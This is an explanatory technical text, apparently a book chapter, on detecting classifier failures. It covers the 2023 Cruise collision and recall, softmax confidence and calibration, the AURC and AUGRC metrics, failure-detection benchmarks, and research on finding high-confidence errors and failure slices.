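Remote review would not have guaranteed the right diagnosis either. One operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing bumps, although the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's conduct, could not interview the operator to verify this. Twenty minutes after the collision, Cruise's incident team still labelled it "Sev-1", its class for minor collisions. The team raised it to the most serious class almost two hours later. An engineer who had looked at data from the remote assistance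 centre sent staff the first message about the car's second movement at 3:45 in the morning, over six hours after the collision.

### The recall and the missing test

On 2 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall (NHTSA 23E-086) of the driverless software on all 950 affected systems. Cruise said the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary, and that this could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

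Cruise did not disclose how the update achieved this. It may have improved the estimate of the location, added a class for uncertain cases or changed the response to side impacts. The car's response to the next unusual collision would depend on which change Cruise made. Handling the one collision known to have gone wrong is a minimum requirement for the new software and provides little evidence of how it would handle others.

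Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, that distance would produce between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average, so Cruise could not have expected to find the defect by watching its cars drive. NHTSA's later review also suggests that driving would rarely have exposed the defect. Of the 2,759 reports it covered, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and only five involved a collision with one.

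Staged impacts would have been a more practical way to find the misclassification. A tester could place a soft dummy on the ground, mostly outside the lidar's view, and let the car hit it at low speed. The tests should vary the dummy's position across the width of the bumper and include limbs that stick out to either side, since a raised leg remained visible in San Francisco. For each impact, the tester would record the true location, the class the car assigned and how the car responded. Any movement with the dummy under the car would count as a failure, even if the class was correct.

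If 300 such impacts produced no failure, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for impacts of that kind is below about 1%. This result would not apply to positions the tester never thought of, but a person lying in front of a car is a foreseeable case.

Simulation can cover many more positions, provided it reproduces what the sensors would miss. A simulator that gives the software every object's exact position would have hidden this defect, because the subsystem would have received a correct track. A tester can also simulate a frontal impact and corrupt the pedestrian's track during the last half second. The software should then keep the car stopped or request help. Repeating the test with a wrong lane edge in the map would cover the combination that occurred on 2 October.

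After the collision, Cruise spent about three weeks running extensive simulations and searching its driving records for similar circumstances. Exponent's investigation did not cover the company's safety systems as a whole, so it does not establish what Cruise had tested before the collision.

### The end of the service

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the collision. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging, even though connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

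The updated software never got a long trial in a driverless service. NHTSA closed its investigation on 14 January 2025. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), records that Cruise had ceased business operations and that no version of its driving software was in use on public roads.

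## Image classifiers and the benchmark that tested their confidence scores

Cruise's public documents do not reveal whether its software attached a confidence score to the location of an impact. An image classifier nearly always has a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to the label it selects. Anyone with correctly labelled images can therefore count the classifier's high-confidence errors and check whether another score would be better at ranking errors below correct answers. Researchers have proposed many other scores, some of which require a second network or dozens of runs per image. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of these scores and found that none beat the classifier's own probability across all the tests.

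### The largest softmax value as a detector

The last layer of a neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If an image has logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so "cat" has a probability of 54.6/64.7, or 0.84.

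The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing. Because the exponential function grows so fast, modest gaps produce probabilities close to 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest softmax value as a failure detector for images, text and speech. These are their results for errors on three image collections:

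| Images | Error rate | Average confidence of the errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

If the errors on digits have an average confidence of 86%, at least three in ten of them must have confidence above 80%, so flagging only outputs below 80% would miss those. The score still ranks errors well because correct labels usually have even higher confidence. But when errors are rare, even an AUROC of 0.97 can leave a reviewer with many correct outputs to check. The classifier got 169 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. A reviewer who started with the least confident output would, on average, go through about 295 correct digits before reaching any given error.

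Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave the digit classifier images of random noise. It assigned digits to these images with an average confidence of 91%. Real digits typically got even higher scores, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.90.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Section one described simple classifiers whose confidence rises with distance from the boundary between two classes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of deep network has the same property.

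These networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any image, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as the pattern of active units stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries.

Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor *α*. The input moves outwards along a straight ray. A ray can cross only finitely many boundaries, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region the logit of class *k* is *α*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ, where the network's weights determine *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ. The gap between the logits of classes *k* and *j* is then

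*α*(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ).

If no two classes have the same *v* in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, this gap grows in proportion to *α* for almost every *x*. The largest softmax value then approaches 1, even though there may be no training data near the input.

Raising the acceptance threshold does not help, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Dividing all the logits by 2 does not help either, because the classifier reaches the same confidence at about twice the distance. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify such inputs.

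Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture can't be moved outwards forever and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The 91% confidence on noise was measured and doesn't follow from the proof. But the proof does show that confidence doesn't have to fall as inputs become stranger.

Radial basis function networks behave differently because they compute their logits from the input's distance to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of these examples, the logits approach zero and every class gets nearly the same probability, so with ten classes the confidence falls towards 10%. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

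They also changed the training so that half of each batch consisted of noise images, for which the network had to give all classes equal probability. Because a slightly altered noise image could still get high confidence, they searched near each one for the version that got the highest confidence and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while the error rate on the original task stayed about the same.

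### Temperature scaling

Confidence can also be too high on ordinary images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the confidence in "cat" from the earlier example falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The label stays the same because the logits keep their order.

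To choose *T*, an engineer runs the trained classifier on labelled images and adds up −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A correct label with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident errors raise the total most. The engineer picks the *T* that gives the lowest total. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) formulates this as a convex optimisation problem, which makes the best value easy to find. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examines the elementary properties of temperature scaling.

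With two classes, temperature scaling does not change how predictions rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of images ranked by confidence. Suppose the highest logit of image A is 1 above the second and 10 above the third, while that of image B is 2 above both others. Before scaling, A has a confidence of 0.73 and B has 0.79. With *T* = 2, A has 0.62 and B has 0.58, so a reviewer who starts with the least confident predictions would now see B before A. Such changes can make the ranking better or worse, because the engineer chose *T* to improve the probabilities, not the ranking.

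*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates the difference between calibration and ranking with two simulated models that assign identical labels. Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 2 compresses the same values into the range from 0.9 to 1, so its average confidence is 95% even though it is right half the time. In the simulation, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. Both models rank their predictions equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

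### Measuring the classifier and the detector together

Comparing detectors requires a measure that works for any score, including scores that are not probabilities. The usual starting point is the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the selective risk (the error rate among accepted outputs) averaged over all coverages, so lower values are better.

A classifier with an error rate of 10% has an AURC of about 0.1 if its scores are random, because the selective risk is about 10% at every coverage. If its scores rank every error below every correct output, the selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 90% and then climbs to 10%, so the AURC is about 0.005. Higher accuracy also lowers the AURC, even when the scores are random.

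Jaeger and colleagues wanted a measure with this second property because some detectors change the classifier. For example, a detector that needs a different training method may make the classifier less accurate. If the additional errors are easy to spot, the AUROC goes up even though users receive more wrong labels.

This happened in a milder form with ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a simple score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with different units randomly switched off and averages the softmax values. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the whole system had a lower AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets.

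### One benchmark for four research fields

Before Jaeger and colleagues' work, four research communities had largely tested their detectors separately. One looked for misclassified images, another looked for images unlike the training data, a third studied letting a classifier decline to answer (the reject option), and a fourth estimated uncertainty. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the four share a goal, since a user wants to stop wrong labels whatever caused them.

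Researchers who study unfamiliar images usually test whether a confidence score can separate them from familiar ones, regardless of whether the classifier labels them correctly. Such a test penalises a detector for accepting an unfamiliar image that the classifier labelled correctly, and rewards it for accepting a familiar image that the classifier labelled wrongly. The same problem affects one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's weakest results, an AUROC of 0.61 for a program that tags parts of speech. They trained the program on newspaper text and tested it on blogs, and they counted every word from a blog as abnormal, including those the program tagged correctly.

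The benchmark instead asks whether the label is wrong, and it covers several ways in which images can differ from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate these with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears:

| Kind of test | Example | Can the classifier be right? |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | An ordinary photo of a bear | Yes |
| Corruption | A blurred photo of a bear | Yes |
| Sub-class shift | An ape of a breed missing from the training data | Yes |
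| New class, similar setting | A meerkat | No |
| New class, different setting | A house number | No |

Most work on unfamiliar images had used only images from new classes. Jaeger and colleagues considered it unrealistic to assume that all failures come from such images. A camera in use will also produce blurred pictures, and nobody knows in advance which problem the next picture will have.

The benchmark used six main image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities to two of them. The researchers trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design. The transformers had already been trained on a large general image collection. The researchers tested the largest softmax value, the largest logit, ConfidNet, several scores from 50 runs with dropout, and two methods that train the classifier to indicate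 uncertainty. With the transformers they also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images.

Softmax scores, from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, were best or close to best in every kind of test except those with new classes. The table compares the single-run softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Values are AURC multiplied by 1,000.

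| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Sub-classes missing from training | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the share of failures differs between tests. In the last three rows, every image of a new class counts as a failure, so even a good detector has a high AURC.

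The Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three tests with new classes, but its AURC was more than twice as high on missing sub-classes. This is plausible because the distance measures how unusual an image is compared with the training data, which is only indirectly related to whether the label is wrong. A kind of ape missing from the training data may look unusual and still be easy to label "ape".

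Other methods also did well on some datasets. With a convolutional network, ConfidNet halved the AURC on tissue images without a shift, from 10.1 to 5.0, although results on this collection varied a lot between runs. On wildlife photographs, it more than doubled the AURC, from 62 to 143. A developer who had tested it only on tissue images would have misjudged how well it works elsewhere.

The softmax scores also look slightly better than they should, because the result counts the better of two versions. On shifted tissue images, the transformer's single-run score had an AURC of 62.5, while the average over dropout runs had 304. Someone choosing a detector before deployment doesn't know which version will do better. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the convolutional networks were small by the standards of the time, so the exact values are weak evidence about larger systems.

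The benchmark also revealed a fault in how researchers commonly compute the baseline. At the usual 32-bit precision, a softmax value rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit is about 17 above the rest. All predictions that round to 1 get the same score, so the score cannot separate the correct ones from the errors. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the scores and lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. Higher precision fixes the problem, and so does temperature scaling before the softmax, because it shrinks the gaps between logits. Earlier studies that overlooked this may have made their own methods look better than they were.

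### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues had asked a narrower question, which was how well confidence scores detect errors on the kind of medical image a classifier was built for, without deliberate shifts. They compared nine scores on six image collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None consistently beat the softmax value, and the result was the same on two other network designs for the scores the researchers could retest.

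The scores had an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, which is clearly better than guessing. But even when one in five correct labels went to review as a false alarm, the share of missed errors was very high on most collections. Review is not a perfect safeguard either, as Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even expert readers.

TrustScore, one of the scores, worked well on some image collections and poorly on others. It compares an image's distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest ones of any other class, measured in the network's internal representation. It did poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in that representation, so the nearest neighbours provided little evidence about the right label.

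In the medical tests, Bernhardt and colleagues also used ensembles, averaging the softmax values of three separately trained networks. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at detecting the errors that remained.

A different use of ensembles did better on a related task. Segmentation networks mark every pixel that belongs to an organ or a tumour, but a reviewer needs one score for the whole scan. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors on five collections of 3D scans, including scans that differed from the training data. The best detector scored each scan by the average overlap between the outlines that different networks produced for it.

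This method compares redundant parts, like the comparison on flight 1829, and has the same weakness. If the networks have learned the same mistake from their shared training data, their outlines will agree and the score will be high despite the mistake. On these collections, the outlines evidently differed often enough for the overlap to be useful.

### Changing the training

The benchmark mostly compared confidence scores for classifiers trained in similar ways, so it left open whether different training could produce better scores. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) proposes a method based on the idea that overconfidence comes partly from atypical training images. Its example is an image labelled "horse" that shows a human body with a horse's head. A person might give that label a confidence of about 50%, but ordinary training keeps pushing the network towards certainty,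 and its confidence ends up at 95%.

The method compares statistics of the network's internal features for each image with those for thousands of images it has classified correctly. It then changes how strongly training pulls the logits of unusual images towards their labels. The confidence score depends only on the proportions between the logits, because training can increase their overall size without the network learning anything new.

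On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with many more classes, this lowered the AURC for ordinary errors from 72.7 to 64.7, again multiplied by 1,000. Accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.4%, so most of the improvement came from better ranking. The new method was slightly worse when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the correct labels. It also accepted 65% of the errors, compared with 64% for the softmax score. For the softmax score, that reduces the error rate from 24% among all outputs to about 17% among accepted ones, which would be far too high for most uses without further checks.

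The ranking of methods still depended on the kind of failure. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, one competing training method, FMFP, had an AURC of 69.8, and adding the new method worsened it to 73.2. When half the test images were house numbers, adding the new method improved FMFP's AURC from 345 to 321.

A score called SIRC supplements the softmax score with a second source of information about unfamiliar images. In the same ImageNet tests, SIRC had almost the same AURC as softmax on ordinary images, 72.9 against 72.7. With unfamiliar images of textures mixed in, it was slightly better, at 346 against 351. SIRC also avoided the large losses of pure distance measures.

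### How heavily should a confident error count?

All these comparisons depend on AURC, which members of the same research group argued against two years after recommending it. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that a few very confident errors can dominate the result. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is called AUGRC.

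Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and one is wrong. The table shows what happens when the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, and when it has the second highest.

| Coverage | Selective risk, error first | Selective risk, error second | Generalised risk, error first | Generalised risk, error second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
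| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average over all ten coverages | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The only difference is at 10% coverage, where the system accepts a single prediction. Moving the error down one place cuts AURC by a third and AUGRC by a tenth. In a test with 10,000 images, an error in the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, and twice as much to AUGRC.

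AUGRC also follows directly from accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

In the example, accuracy is 0.9. With the error in first place, the AUROC is 0 and the formula gives 0.095. With the error in second place, the AUROC is 1/9 and the formula gives 0.085. Both results are 0.005 below the averages in the table because the formula includes the part of the curve between zero and 10% coverage. AUGRC is the chance that a prediction picked at random is wrong but still accepted when the confidence of another prediction is used as the threshold.

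Improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC, but it doesn't always lower AURC. When Traub and colleagues compared two detectors on CIFAR-10, the one with the more accurate classifier and the better ranking had the worse AURC because of a few high-confidence errors. Only four of its 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of images. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three detectors on five of the earlier benchmark's six collections.

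Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, had already questioned the weight given to low coverages, since few users would discard more than half their data. They measure the area only between the coverage equal to the classifier's accuracy and full coverage. If a classifier is right 84% of the time, a perfect ranking would have no errors below 84% coverage. This requires perfect ranking, not perfect calibration as Ao and colleagues write, because a calibrated system can still make errors at 99% confidence.

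The range of coverages measured can determine whether one classifier looks better than another. In tests by Ao and colleagues, one ImageNet classifier had a value of 25 over the whole curve and two others had 41 and 42, after subtracting the area that even a perfect ranking would leave. Over the shorter range, all three were between 6.4 and 6.5. The first classifier's advantage came almost entirely from coverages that Ao and colleagues consider irrelevant in practice.

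There are good reasons to give confident errors extra weight, though. A patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted needs to know the selective risk, which is the share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong. Traub and colleagues agree that this is the right measure at a fixed threshold. And if a hospital automated only the easiest tenth of its cases, only the left end of the curve would matter, because those are the cases nobody would review.

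Chow's reasoning supports using the generalised version when every accepted error is equally harmful to the operator, whatever its confidence score. If an accepted error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of *c*, the average loss per output is the generalised risk plus *c* times the share of outputs rejected. AURC is therefore a poor summary of this operator's losses, while AUGRC averages the part caused by accepted errors.

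Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC to both areas, because a more accurate classifier can have a lower risk-coverage curve without being any better at detecting its own errors. AUROC makes sense for comparing scores on one fixed classifier, but choosing between complete systems requires considering accuracy as well. An operator who already knows the threshold can compare the risk and the number of reviews directly at that point.

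Traub and colleagues examined the images behind the most confident errors in the CIFAR-10 comparison and found that many were ambiguous or mislabelled in the test data. A handful of labelling mistakes can therefore determine which detector ranks first under AURC.

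## Searching for a classifier's confident mistakes

The image benchmarks came with a correct label for every test image, but operators usually don't have such labels. When people review only the outputs below the confidence threshold, errors above it never get a correct label and never enter the error log. If engineers then retrain the classifier on that log, they mostly improve it on inputs where its confidence was already low.

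A bank that overlooks a fraudulent card payment will usually find out from the customer, but a company that tries to keep advertisements off pages with hate speech may never learn that its classifier labelled such a page harmless. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses the hate-speech example to explain "unknown unknowns", its name for high-confidence errors. It calls low-confidence errors "known unknowns".

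To find high-confidence errors, someone has to label outputs that look safe. Random sampling is slow when the errors are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 pages, 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them. Checking only the pages it passed as harmless hardly helps, because a reviewer would still read about 19,000 pages for each miss. A random sample is still the best way to estimate the error rate, but someone who wants examples of errors can use any clue about where they are.

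### Paying people to fool the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues made the search a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. A separate group of people whom the researchers trusted judged what each page contained.

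At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random addresses and always claimed the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore gave each type of error its own task and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. An error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned less.

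For comparison, students checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. This standard procedure finds more errors than a uniform sample because it includes many low-confidence outputs. For the hate speech classifier, 27% of the pages from the game were errors, compared with 9% of those in the sample. For an adult content classifier, more than 25% of the pages from the game were errors, compared with 16% of those in the sample. A quarter of the errors from the game were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were near the decision boundary.

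These percentages favour the game somewhat, because workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting and could leave out pages it got right. They measure how many submissions a judge has to check per error, but not how long workers spent searching or how common misclassified pages are on the web.

The researchers then trained a new model using only the pages from the game. It did well on held-out pages from the game, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. It did poorly on the errors from the students' sample, and a model trained on the sample did poorly on the pages from the game, so the two methods had apparently uncovered different kinds of error.

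### A search with a limited number of labels

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that searches a fixed collection of a classifier's outputs and selects the ones a person should label. It needs only each input's features, the classifier's label and its confidence score, so a customer can use it on a classifier bought from another company.

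The method assumes that errors with a shared cause lie close together. Suppose all the dogs in the training photos are black and all the cats are white or brown. The classifier can separate them by colour alone, and it may then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Finding one such error helps locate the others. If the errors were scattered at random, or if the available features didn't distinguish white dogs from white cats, no algorithm would do better than a blind search.

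Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections with a known mismatch between training and test data:

| Collection | Size | Mismatch | Label searched for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences, positive or negative | 10,000 | Groups of negative sentences missing from training | Positive |
| Sentences about films, subjective or objective | 10,000 | Groups of sentences missing from training | Objective |
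| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 50,000 | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive |
| Photos of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Training only on black dogs and on cats that are not black | Cat |

The algorithm searched test outputs that had the label listed in the last column and a confidence above 0.65. It could request true labels for at most 20% of them.

The algorithm first sorts the outputs into groups with short descriptions. A standard program lists candidate patterns, which are combinations of conditions such as "contains this word and not that one". For photos, the conditions refer to small patches of the image. A pattern has a low penalty if it is short and if the outputs that match it have similar features and confidence scores but differ from those that match other patterns. The algorithm repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most ungrouped outputs per unit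 of penalty, until every output belongs to a group.

It then has to divide its queries among the groups. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. A query pays 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, minus a charge of up to 0.2 for the label. The algorithm queries each group once and then always chooses the group with the highest value of

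average payout + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of queries in that group and *N* is the number in all groups. The second term is large for groups with few queries, so the algorithm doesn't give up on a group after one or two correct outputs.

Suppose 20 queries in group A have found 10 errors, and two queries in group B have found none. If labels are free, A has a value of 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06 and B has 0 + 1.76 = 1.76, so the algorithm queries B next. If the classifier keeps giving correct outputs in B, the algorithm returns to A after the sixth query in B.

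The full version also gives old results less weight, because each query removes an output from its group. A result from when a group had 50 outputs left has a weight of 0.8 once 40 remain.

The grouping concentrated the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero if all errors are in one group and highest if they are spread evenly across the groups. The entropy was 32 to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. For comparison, moving errors from an even spread over eight groups to an even spread over four would lower it by a third.

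In the photo test, one group was white chihuahuas, another was white cats and a third was brown dogs. The algorithm rarely queried the white cats, because the training photos had included white cats and the classifier made few errors on them. It queried the chihuahuas often until none were left.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their full method with random selection, with selecting the least confident outputs, and with two ways of selecting the inputs farthest from the training data. On all four datasets, their method came closest to the reward of an ideal strategy. It beat even the distance methods, which had access to the training data.

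In three of the collections, the researchers created the mismatch by removing whole groups from the training data, the situation the method was designed for. The shift from electronics to books is a more natural test. The complete method still performed best there, although a standard bandit algorithm was slightly better at choosing among the same groups.

### Ten copies of one mistake

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that rewarding every confident mistake equally leads to a poor understanding of a classifier's weaknesses. If the tenth misclassified white chihuahua earns the same reward as the first, a bandit algorithm keeps searching near the errors it has already found. When they applied the best bandit strategy to a photo classifier, most of the first mistakes it found were photos of tabby cats near a cage.

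They propose counting how much of the collection the errors help to explain. Each confident output *x* contributes its confidence *c*ₓ multiplied by its similarity to the nearest error found so far:

*U* = Σₓ *c*ₓ · maxₛ sim(*x*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the errors found. Suppose 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.9 form ten groups of ten, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. Ten errors from one group then have a value of 9, and one error from each of the ten groups gives a value of 90. A simple count gives 10 in both cases.

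Bansal and Weld's search always queries the output with the highest expected gain in *U*, which is the estimated chance that the output is wrong times the coverage it would add. On their versions of the four collections, it scored 24 to 46% higher than the bandit algorithm. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of measure, since, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, the bandit algorithm wasn't designed to maximise *U*. On average, their search reached 61% of the value achieved by a search that knew where all the errors were.

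This measure makes sense for a customer who wants to know where a purchased classifier fails. It would be wrong for a hospital that wants to find and correct as many mistaken diagnoses as possible, because every patient matters even if the mistakes are nearly identical.

### Errors at the expected rate

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to both measures. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs that each have a confidence of 0.95 and find 50 errors. By the usual definition, all 50 are unknown unknowns, but a confidence of 0.95 implies 50 errors, so the search has only confirmed that the scores are accurate. If the scores were accurate, reviewers would rarely find more than 65 errors, so finding 120 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The objection matters even more at the threshold of 0.65 used in these experiments,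 because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would be wrong on about a third of the outputs just above that threshold.

Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected, which is the sum of 1 − *c* over the outputs checked. In the example with 120 errors, the ratio is 120/50 = 2.4. If the confidence scores reflected all the information available to the search, the expected ratio would be 1, whichever outputs the search selected. A ratio well above 1 over many queries is evidence that the inputs contain information about errors that the confidence scores don't reflect.

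Their search gives each error a reward of ln(1/(1 − *c*)), which is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 3.00 at 0.95. If the scores are calibrated, the average reward per query is 0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37 at 0.65 and 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.15 at 0.95, so there is little reason to query very confident outputs. If 12% of the outputs at 0.95 are wrong, as in the example, the average reward there rises to 0.36. The search also subtracts the average distance from each output to the nearest error found. This favours spread-out errors, which partly addresses Bansal and Weld's concern.

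Maurer and Bennette tested the search on 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's four collections, with 1,000 outputs per sample and 100 queries. On the two collections of sentences about films, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, and all the methods had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the photos, the classifiers were most overconfident at higher confidence scores, and the new search was usually better. Its median ratio on the photos was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit algorithm.

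When Maurer and Bennette reran the coverage-based search, querying the least confident outputs achieved a higher *U* on all four collections, whereas Bansal and Weld had found the opposite on all four. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the formula, which can give a low-confidence error a high value if confident outputs lie nearby. That may explain their own result, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, because Bansal and Weld used the same formula. The two teams represented the inputs differently, and Maurer and Bennette searched smaller samples, so the ranking of these methods may depend on such details.

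### Errors that a grouped search misses

An algorithm that selects from a fixed collection can't find an error that the collection doesn't contain. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, addressed this by combining the algorithm with paid workers. They approximated the classifier with simple rules, such as "a film review that contains *best* but not *bad* is positive". A worker then saw a review that matched one of these rules. If the classifier had labelled it wrongly, the worker reported the error. Otherwise the worker rewrote the review to be negative but still match the rule, for example by adding that the best part was the closing credits.

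After subtracting the cost of the work, this approach was 32 to 69% more productive than the bandit algorithm on three collections of text. The rules helped on two of the collections but made little difference on the film reviews, probably because they described the classifier poorly, with a precision of only 61%. Some of the errors were in texts that the workers had written to order, and users might never submit anything similar.

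Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) point out in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that photos are much harder to rewrite than reviews, and that a search by groups will miss thinly scattered errors. They propose examining every confident output. For each image, their method compares the images that the network represents as similar with those that people describe in similar words. If the two sets differ a lot, the image's label is suspect. A network trained without images of aeroplanes labelled one "bird" with a confidence of 0.999, but a person's caption would place it near other aeroplanes.

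The method needs a caption for every image, which may cost more than labelling a sample. Han and colleagues took their captions from an existing dataset. They added the images they found to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier became more accurate. It also became less confident in some of its remaining errors, so an ordinary confidence threshold could then send those errors to a reviewer.

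### From single errors to failure classes

Before an engineer can decide what to fix, someone has to recognise what the errors in a list share and define a failure class, such as "white dogs labelled as cats". Machine-learning researchers call a group of inputs with a shared attribute a slice. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model performs unusually badly. It starts from labelled data and usually considers errors at every level of confidence.

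*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for treatment. Hospital records may not note whether a drain is visible, in which case an engineer can't sort the errors by that attribute.

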